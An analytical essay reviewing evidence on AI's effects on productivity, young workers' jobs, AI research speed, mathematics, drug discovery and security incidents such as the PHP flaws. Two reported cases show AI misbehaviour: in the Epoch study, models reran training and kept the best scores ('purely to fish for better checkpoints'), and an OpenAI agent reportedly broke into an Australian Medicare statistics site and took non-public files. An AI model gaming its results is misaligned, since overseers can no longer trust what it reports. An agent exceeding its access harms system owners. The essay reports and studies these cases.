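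If AI were already raising national productivity, the effect should appear first in information, finance and professional services, where people use AI most. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) compares these industries with less exposed ones, such as construction and transport. Productivity has grown faster in the exposed industries, but the gap has been fairly steady over time, so it probably reflects older differences between industries. In experiments, people consistently finish particular tasks faster with AI tools. But those gains can disappear before they reach a firm's total output, as in the software firms where code review held up the benefits of faster coding.

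Furman thinks he can see a small increase in productivity from AI "if you squint", but he calls the signs debatable. This seems about right, since the data are consistent with AI adding a few tenths of a percentage point a year to productivity growth or having no effect at all.

### Jobs for young workers

Studies of employment seem to contradict one another, mainly because they compare different people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links surveys of Danish workers to official records of their pay. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel and colleagues, Yale Budget Lab, 2025) tracks the mix of occupations across the American workforce. Two papers from September 2026 look at new graduates: the Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* and Fairlie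 and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*.

| Study | Comparison | Latest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers aged 22 to 25 in more and less exposed jobs | June 2026 | Employment 19% lower than if it had kept pace |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers and workplaces that did and did not adopt chatbots | December 2024 | No average effect above 2% on pay or hours |
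| Yale Budget Lab | The mix of occupations now and in earlier technological shifts | October 2026 update | No clear effect |
| *Graduating into Disruption* | New graduates, by their degree's exposure to AI | September 2026 | Employment down 5 points and earnings down 13% for the most exposed |
| Fairlie and Wu | Recent graduates, older graduates and young people without degrees | August 2026 | No significant rise in unemployment |

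Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. The 19 per cent figure is the fall relative to those other occupations (1 − 0.89/1.10). Older workers show no comparable gap. The first version of the study, from August 2025, reported a 13 per cent relative fall, and a later one reported 16 per cent, but those estimates also adjusted for what was happening at each firm. Without that adjustment, the relative fall was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it has grown by four points in about a year.

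The 19 per cent shortfall compares young people's employment in exposed jobs with their employment in other jobs, so it is not the share who are out of work. Suppose 100 young people work in each kind of job, and ten of those in exposed jobs would now take the other kind instead. Employment falls to 90 in exposed jobs and rises to 110 in the others. The shortfall is 18 per cent, although everyone has a job. The real numbers look fairly similar, except that total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by about 2 per cent, while employment in every older age group grew.

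The two studies of graduates are consistent with this account. The Census Bureau paper finds that graduates with the most exposed degrees earn less partly because they end up in lower-paying sectors. Someone who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop does not count as unemployed, so they would not appear in the unemployment figures Fairlie and Wu used. Fairlie and Wu did check for people who want a job but have stopped looking, and found no significant increase in that group either.

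It is still unclear how much of the fall AI has caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that the fall remains when they exclude technology companies and computer occupations, and when they account for interest rates and remote work. It is also concentrated in jobs where people use AI mostly to automate tasks, which is hard to explain by interest rates alone. But the gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in their payroll data. They describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

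The Danish study is the most direct test because it records who uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, teaching and customer support. They compared changes in pay and hours between workers who had adopted chatbots and similar workers who had not. If pay rose by 8 per cent among adopters and 7.5 per cent among non-adopters, the estimated effect would be half a percentage point. Their estimates all centre on zero, even for people who use chatbots every day and report large time savings.

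Humlum and Vestergaard also find that early-career employment in exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark, much as it has in America. But it has not fallen more at workplaces that encourage chatbot use than at those that don't. If AI were replacing junior staff, one would expect larger falls at the workplaces that encourage it, so this is good evidence against the simplest explanation of the American figures, at least up to 2024.

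Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't would miss some ways AI could reduce employment. A firm that hasn't adopted AI might stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work in two years, or cut staff because it lost customers to a firm that uses AI. The Danish records also end in December 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot. The agents of 2026 can do much longer tasks, so the Danish results are weaker evidence about what is happening now.

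The Yale findings fit either view of young workers. Gimbel and colleagues found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in earlier technological shifts, such as the arrival of personal computers, but that the change had begun before AI became common at work. An update on 14 October 2026 again found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). A problem in one small group can easily go unnoticed in data on the whole workforce. If young people in exposed jobs make up 4 per cent of workers, an 11 per cent fall in their number amounts to less than half a per cent of the workforce.

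All this is strong evidence against mass unemployment from AI so far. Even in the payroll data, total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent overall. The evidence of harm to young workers is suggestive, and the harm seems to come from firms not hiring rather than from firing. Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that the same may be true of the whole labour market, where slower hiring would barely raise unemployment at first.

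### Small effects or early ones

These results could mean that AI's effects are small and will stay small. Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would be too small to see in national data. The data so far are broadly consistent with his estimate.

The other reading is that it is too soon to tell. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had been buying computers for decades, yet labour productivity had grown by only about 1.5 per cent a year since the early 1970s, a puzzle that became known as the productivity paradox. In the mid-1990s growth rose to almost 3 per cent, and it stayed there for about a decade before slowing again.

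Economists have since offered an explanation called the productivity J-curve. When a firm adopts a new technology, its employees spend time on training, redesigning their work and trying things that fail. This time is an investment, but it is mostly left out of official statistics because the firm does not sell the result. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, like the letter J.

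Suppose 100 people produce $10 million of goods a year, and their firm asks five of them to spend a year reorganising the work around AI. Output falls to $9.5 million, so measured productivity drops by 5 per cent. This understates the firm's progress because it leaves out the value of the new methods the five are developing. Those methods make everyone 8 per cent more productive. When the five return to their old jobs, output rises to $10.8 million, and measured productivity jumps by almost 14 per cent, which exaggerates the improvement.

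Some evidence supports each part of this story. *What will AI mean for the labour market*, a Federal Reserve official's speech reprinted in World Commerce Review, cites research on manufacturers whose productivity fell after they adopted new technology and later rose above its old level. In a Danish study, about 17 per cent of chatbot users at workplaces that actively support AI had taken on new tasks, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use. But the study measures pay and hours, so it cannot show whether these firms will become more productive.

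The J-curve is a plausible reason why moderate productivity gains might be missing from the data, but it could not hide an explosion in productivity. To conceal half a percentage point of productivity growth every year, unmeasured work would have to take up an extra 0.5 per cent of working time each year. In a 40-hour week, that is 12 more minutes than the year before, or 48 minutes after four years, which seems possible for office workers who are learning to use AI. Concealing ten percentage points would take four more hours a week every year, which people would surely notice.

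The comparison with computers also has a weakness. Economists remember Solow's remark mainly because productivity growth later picked up, while fashionable technologies that never delivered aren't remembered as paradoxes. Even the computer boom raised annual productivity growth by only about 1.5 percentage points for a decade. A repeat would make people much richer than Acemoglu expects, but growth would still be far from explosive.

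### Data that could separate the two readings

The two readings imply different outcomes as people use AI more heavily. If the effects are merely at an early stage, productivity growth in finance, information and professional services should start to exceed growth in construction and transport by a wider margin. Soto and colleagues recommend watching for this. The margin has to widen because exposed industries already had faster growth. If daily use rose from 10 to 30 per cent of workers and the margin did not change, it would be much harder to argue that shallow use was the problem.

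Firms' records would be more informative than industry averages. Researchers could group firms by how long they have used AI and see whether output per worker dips in the first year or two and then rises. If AI's effects are small, the firms that started earliest should look much like the rest. Denmark has most of the necessary records, but Humlum and Vestergaard had firms' financial accounts only up to 2022. Surveys could also measure how many hours employees spend on training and reorganisation. If those hours were rising quickly, measured productivity would be understating the gains. If they were few or had stopped rising, the J-curve could no longer explain weak results.

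Official statistics are not yet good enough to show how AI affects the economy. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) lists basic questions that remain unanswered, including how many firms use AI and what they use it for. America's national accounts have no separate entry for AI. Economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles those accounts, tried to estimate its effect indirectly in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. Their main model suggests that AI raises productivity, but the result is less robust when they change the date they assume AI became widespread.

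## Whether AI speeds up research

Economic statistics mostly reflect what people do with AI in jobs that already exist. AI could have a larger effect by doing research, because new ideas are the main source of long-run growth. If it can do research, academic and practical importance become hard to separate. A result that interests only specialists today might lead to a better AI model next year, which might then help design a drug or a computer chip. If AI can't do research, each new model is one more tool, and its effects depend on how quickly firms and hospitals learn to use it.

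AI research leads to practical change most directly through AI that does research, because such AI can help build better AI, unless ideas get harder to find too quickly. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that AI agents at the leading companies now write code, fix research software and run experiments, while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

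### The length of task that AI can complete

The best-known measure of progress towards automated research is METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. METR times people on a large set of mostly software tasks, runs the models on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. A simple version of the curve is

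probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one-half. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person 6 hours and 45 minutes, and 99 per cent of the time on tasks that take 16 minutes. A long horizon therefore does not mean that anyone can leave the model alone for that long. It also says nothing about how long the model itself takes, which may be much less.

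Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, when the best model reached about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In coding and optimisation, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

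The exact length of a horizon is less certain than the trend. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The trend could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

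Multiplying the length of a task by a given factor also doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but it cannot explain the leading models' recent gains, because they passed 30 minutes long ago.

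A more serious limit is that most of the tasks have answers a computer can check, and developers train their models on that kind of problem. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's latest tests support the warning. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Time horizons show that AI can carry out long, well-defined tasks, which are a large part of research, but they don't measure whether it can decide which work is worth doing.

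### Inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Records of how researchers use AI avoid some of the problems with tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

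The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users used up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are useful, but it doesn't pay list prices for its own agents, so other employers would need larger benefits to justify the same use.

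An agent's success rate doesn't show how much it speeds up research, which also depends on how long its work takes to review. If a researcher's whole job consisted of tasks like these and delegating them took no time, agents that completed 46 per cent would leave the researcher 54 per cent of the work, making it possible to do 1/0.54, or 1.85, times as much. If reviewing each attempt took a quarter as long as doing the task, the researcher would spend 0.25 + 0.54, or 79 per cent, of the original time, and the gain would fall to 1.27 times. OpenAI's sample also consists of tasks that researchers chose to delegate. They may pick tasks they expect agents to manage, which would overstate the agents' ability, or pick harder ones as the agents improve, which would understate progress.

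Even so, the figures suggest that ordinary research is much harder for AI than METR's tasks are. A success rate of 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours implies a time horizon of roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) finds a wider gap when the required success rate is 80 per cent, with estimates based on METR's data 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's agents reach 80 per cent only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes.

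The 80 per cent comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because some requests people make at work are impossible. If a fifth were impossible, even an agent that never made a mistake would score only 80 per cent. Naam discusses this objection, which matters less at the 50 per cent level, where a large gap remains. A good explanation for the remaining gap is that METR's tasks come with everything needed to finish them, whereas a colleague's request often depends on past conversations and undocumented code.

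METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure the speed of research directly. METR concluded that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic let METR see extensive internal data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also says that much of this evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The main public evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores, so it may give too much weight to work that is easy to check.

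If AI has doubled the pace, it must have multiplied researchers' own work by much more. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, explains why:

1. Models improve through better methods and more computing. If each normally contributes half of the progress and computing grows as before, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). If methods contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.
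2. Researchers need computing to test new methods. If labour and experiments matter equally and the computing for experiments grows no faster than usual, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times as much labour, because the square root of nine is three.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes still more labour to keep up the pace.

Cotra estimates that AI multiplies labour about tenfold, with wide uncertainty. This is consistent with informal reports from Anthropic's staff that AI speeds them up about twelvefold, though people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them. If her calculation is right, doing ten times as much thinking and coding only doubles the rate of progress, because experiments still need chips. That would be a large effect, but short of the wildest hopes.

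### Research without a known answer

Two studies tested AI on whole research projects instead of pieces of them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI told Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with a method people had recently published, in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen this method. Each could use 3,000 hours of time on specialised chips but had no internet access.

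Neither came close to matching the human method's gain. Sol achieved 35 per cent of it on a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for the slowdown, the figure fell to 15 per cent, and even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not work.

Both models also reported misleading results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, and Fable 5 described the repeats in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Training scores vary by chance, so this makes a useless method look good. If identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the true score. Somebody has to check for this, which takes up some of the time automation was supposed to save.

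Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the paper describing the human method. They did better but still failed to match that method, so the problem cannot be only a lack of ideas and must also include difficulty carrying them out.

The test covers one discovery in one field, and the comparison is demanding. People publish the methods that worked, so the models had to match a success picked from many human attempts, most of which presumably failed. Epoch did not give a group of ordinary researchers the same budget to see how many would have done better.

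The other study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis et al., 2026), used questions that had no published answer. Kirgis and colleagues asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to write down their main research questions, then gave these to leading AI agents along with thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the questions rejected both results. Two projects are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the judges already had their own answers in mind. The study also doesn't measure how much the agents would have helped if those researchers had guided them.

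*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that generates an idea, runs the experiments and writes the manuscript. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a workshop attached to a major conference. The workshop accepts 70 per cent of submissions, so this result shows that the paper was competent, but not that it was useful.

These failures are compatible with a large acceleration at Anthropic. Its researchers choose the questions and notice when a result looks suspicious, whereas Epoch and Kirgis and colleagues left everything to the agents. A lot of AI research also consists of improving a known metric or reducing a known cost, and AI can help with that before it can judge which research questions are worth pursuing. The evidence supports a substantial speed-up of AI research with people in charge, but not the idea that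 AI could now do the research without them.

### Famous theorems and working programs

AI has transformed research most clearly in mathematics, where a computer can check a finished proof. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a year. OpenAI's *Milestone* page reports that in May one of the company's models disproved a central conjecture, open for 80 years, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

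The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Understanding AI reported the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), and the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it the next day. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It implies that the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a trillion is off by at most about 1.1 million, out of nearly 38 billion.

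The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a major advance for mathematicians, because many theorems that assumed the hypothesis no longer need to. It changes much less for people who use primes. They already had an exact count of the primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate of that count is off by only 38,263. Engineers were also already acting on the strong belief that the hypothesis was true, which the proof has now confirmed.

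Proving that a method is always correct can make little practical difference, as encryption shows. Many encryption keys need prime numbers about 300 digits long, so software has to test whether a number is prime. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a test that is always correct if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) confirms that Alpöge and Claude proved the form Miller needed. But for a 300-digit number, the guaranteed version of the test takes about a million rounds. Programs instead use a random version, which after 40 rounds mistakes a composite number for a prime less than once in a trillion trillion tries. Removing that risk isn't worth making the test 25,000 times slower.

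The proof doesn't help anyone break encryption either. It gives no fast way to factor large numbers, and a codebreaker whose method relied on the hypothesis could have assumed it was true without a proof.

A faster algorithm may be no more practical than a proof about primes. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams present faster methods for two standard problems, based on a proof by an internal Anthropic model. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of *n* places. The obvious methods take roughly n² and n³ steps, and many computer scientists believed that no method could lower those exponents. The new methods lower them only to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

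The table compares these savings with those from Volker Strassen's 1969 breakthrough, a method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers. The table ignores overheads, the extra work a more complicated method does whatever the size of the grids.

| Problem | Exponent before | Exponent after | Reduction in steps when n is a million | Size at which steps halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | 2 | 1.9992 | 1.1% | about 10^376 |
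| APSP | 3 | 2.9995 | 0.7% | about 10^602 |
| Matrix multiplication (Strassen) | 3 | 2.81 | 93% | about 36 |

The new 3SUM method would halve the work only on a list with more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, about 10^80. On any real list, even a small overhead would make it slower than the old method. Delivery companies will therefore keep planning routes as before.

The results matter to theory because computer scientists had used the old exponents to argue that many other problems must be slow to solve. A fast method for one of these problems, such as finding out whether any three of *n* points lie on a straight line, would also give a fast method for 3SUM or APSP. Those arguments no longer work as they stood, so researchers now have a reason to look for faster methods that people had thought impossible.

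That search might make the results useful. Once somebody breaks a barrier by a tiny amount, others often break it by more, and a later method might save enough to justify its overheads. Programmers sometimes use Strassen's method on large matrices, but the methods that later lowered the exponent to about 2.37 were too cumbersome to use. In October OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, as Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). For matrices with 10,000 rows, that means a thousand times fewer steps than the schoolbook method, before overheads. Training AI consists largely of multiplying matrices, so a version with small overheads would be worth a fortune, but a millionfold overhead would outweigh the savings.

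Pure mathematics can also have uses that nobody foresaw. Leonhard Euler published the theorem behind the RSA encryption system in 1763, and RSA's inventors used it more than two centuries later, in 1977. AI could shorten such delays by searching for uses as well as proofs, but most theorems never have a practical use.

Mathematics therefore partly supports the view that general AI is an academic matter, because AI can overturn an entire academic field within months without changing the economy. The underlying ability may affect the economy sooner than the mathematical results do, since a model that can construct and check a very long argument may also be good at finding faults in software.

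### Drugs have to be tried on patients

Researchers can only find out whether a drug works by giving it to patients and waiting, whereas mathematicians can check a proof as soon as it exists. Rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, is further along in development than almost any other drug that AI has helped find. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), its maker announced the start of a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, so the drug might be available in 2029 or 2030.

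A better model would not shorten that wait by much, because it takes time to see whether the lungs of people on the drug deteriorate more slowly than the lungs of people without it. But more drugs could succeed even if trials stay slow. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If AI picked better candidates and only eight in ten failed, the same number of trials would yield twice as many treatments. Companies could also run more trials at once if they could find the patients and the money. AI might therefore greatly increase the flow of new drugs, but patients would not notice for about a decade. New batteries, crops and building materials need physical tests too, though most of these are quicker than a drug trial.

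### Why the gains before 2030 look small

In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled for the Anthropic Institute, GDP in 2030 is 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI. Nearly all of the gain comes from AI doing existing work, because faster innovation adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity.

Physical tasks limit how much AI can speed up research in the model, which does not allow for rapid progress in robotics. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks in production at 0.5. If the same figure held for research and half of research spending went on physical tasks, unlimited cognitive work at no cost would only double research input.

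The other reason is that extra ideas take time to build up. A one-off increase in research effort raises the stock of ideas in the long run but not its long-run growth rate. Suppose new ideas normally raise productivity by 1 per cent a year, and AI increases the yearly flow of ideas by 5 per cent in 2027, 10 per cent in 2028, 15 per cent in 2029 and 20 per cent in 2030. Those extra ideas would add 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 per cent to productivity, or half a per cent in total. Even if AI doubled the flow throughout those four years, productivity would end up only about 4 per cent higher.

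Korinek and colleagues call their result "likely a lower bound". The most important feedback they leave out is faster research leading to better AI, because each scenario fixes in advance how many tasks AI can affect and how much it saves on them. The acceleration that METR reports at Anthropic could bring the extreme scenario closer, but it would not appear in the model as a gain from innovation. The small figure is good evidence that AI-assisted science in general will add little to output by 2030, but it is almost no evidence about what happens if AI speeds up its own development.

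The model may also overestimate how quickly new ideas raise output. Its equation for output assumes that an idea makes workers more productive as soon as it joins the stock of ideas, but a drug that AI discovers in 2027 would probably not reach patients until well after 2030.

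## Social and security effects that output figures miss

A drug that AI helps to discover could give patients ten more healthy years and still add little to GDP. GDP would include the price of the drug and whatever the patients produced if they went back to work, but not the value they place on those extra years. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more to people's well-being than AI's effect on growth.

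GDP also leaves out things people get for free. If someone asks a free chatbot a tax question instead of paying an accountant $100, they are better off, but GDP falls by $100 unless they spend the money on something else.

Many harms have no price either, such as a loss of privacy or a manipulated election. Repairing damage can even raise GDP. If a government pays $10 million to rebuild its computers after an attack, the payment counts towards GDP as government spending, though the country only gets back what it had before. Short disasters hardly affect annual figures. A country that stopped all work for a day would lose at most 1/365, or about 0.27 per cent, of its annual output.

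Economists can put a rough price on some of these effects by asking what people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford, used a standard American figure of $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. New treatments that lowered everyone's risk by that much would be worth the same amount per person, even if GDP barely moved.

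Jones used the figure to ask how much America should spend on preventing an AI catastrophe. If the catastrophe had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone over two decades, avoiding it would be worth about 5 per cent of GDP a year. He noted that this ignores whether the spending would work. He also thought $100 billion a year would be easy to justify. That is about $300 per American, or $6,000 over 20 years, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of death from 1 per cent to 0.94 per cent. Nobody knows whether it would, or how large the risk is.

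### Why harm could come sooner than the gains

Jones expects AI's benefits to arrive slowly because essential tasks that still need people limit the gains from improving the others. In an essay with the same title as the talk, Jones adds that these weak links may speed up the harm, because breaking one link can make a whole chain useless. For example, the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because a cheap rubber seal failed.

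The weak-link formula shows how lopsided this is. Suppose production consists of 20 equally important tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The table shows how total output changes when only one task changes.

| Quantity of one task | Change in total output |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times as much | +5.3% |
| Twice as much | +2.6% |
| Half as much | −4.8% |
| A tenth as much | −31% |
| A thousandth as much | −98% |

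AI might only have to match the best human hackers to do serious damage, whereas it would have to learn nearly every task, including physical ones, to make growth explode. In an interview that McDowell (2026) introduced for Stanford's business school, Jones said that Mythos, an Anthropic model, seemed to have reached that level of hacking already. His examples of possible attacks were one on the electricity grid and one that set bank balances to zero. His simulations of slow growth had at first reassured him, because he thought AI capable of designing a deadly virus might also be 20 or 30 years away, but he is now more worried than he was a year ago.

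But an attacker's plan is also a chain of steps. Someone who wants to release a new virus has to design, make and spread it, and failure at any step ends the attempt. Jones accepts that this might require a laboratory. Weak links should therefore delay harm that takes a lot of physical work more than harm that a computer can do by itself.

Backups also protect against broken links, provided they don't share the same fault. If a system and its backup each fail independently on one day in 100, both fail on the same day only once in 10,000 days. But one attack can stop both if they run the same faulty software.

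### The PHP emergency

PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, is one such shared part. In August 2026 the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, during an OpenAI-funded audit. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that Google's Wiz team independently found the same flaw and a second one some weeks later, using models from Google and OpenAI. Either flaw could let a stranger run programs on a server without logging in, and both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

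News of the flaw spread before a fix was ready. The European Union's cyber agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take systems offline. Many websites went offline in the two days before PHP's developers released the fixes on 21 October. Banks in Japan also went offline. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to install the fixes.

Attackers tried to exploit the flaws immediately, but had little success at first. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 22 October 2026) reported that Cloudflare, which shields websites from attack, had counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that by late October some attacks had succeeded, but there had been no mass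 exploitation.

A few targeted attacks did real damage. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes a breach in which attackers reached login secrets at a European government body. There were signs that they had used AI agents. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (28 October 2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls and attacks on targets in four countries.

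These events support Jones in one respect. Faults in a single shared part interrupted banks and many websites within days, and people protecting themselves, rather than attackers, caused most of the interruption. But it was short, and no wider collapse followed. Even if a tenth of a country's economy had stopped for two days, the loss would have been about 0.05 per cent of annual output.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether October was a real emergency or an overreaction. It is hard to tell, because precautions that work also remove the evidence that they were needed. Two teams using AI independently found one of the flaws only weeks apart, so criminals might have found it too. Calif used only models that anyone could get. But Germany's cybersecurity office thought the flaws were harder to exploit than people had expected.

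AI's share of the credit is also in dispute. OpenAI presents the discovery as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do, whereas Calif says its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that PHP's small team of maintainers had known about one bug for two years. The bigger problem may therefore have been fixing flaws rather than finding them. In November PHP released fixes for seven more critical flaws, and *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) notes that one of October's fixes had been incomplete.

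If AI finds 50 flaws a month and maintainers can fix only 20, the backlog of unfixed flaws grows by 30 a month. Each one is a danger if attackers have similar AI. Better AI could eventually also write the fixes, but somebody would still have to test them, and millions of website owners would have to install them.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September.

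The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, regarded the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026). He also complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) draws on emails and texts that show there were also delays within the government, and worry among officials in Canberra.

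A statistics website is not an essential link, so the breach is weak evidence for Jones's argument about sudden economic damage. It matters because officials in Australia blamed the company that made the agent, whereas Jones imagines a criminal misusing a powerful model. If agents can break into systems while doing their work, each one is a possible attacker, and screening customers carefully would not be enough to prevent harm.

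The three-month delay may matter more than the files. If an agent had copied passwords instead of statistics, anyone who obtained them could have used them all winter, because the government would have had no reason to change them. Neither case would have shown up in GDP.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

One would expect AI to help less with harm that requires skilled hands than with hacking, which happens entirely on computers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off.

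Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, a difference of one is almost no evidence of whether AI helped or hindered. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 40 per cent would succeed with AI and 19 per cent without it. Because the tasks proved much harder than that, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

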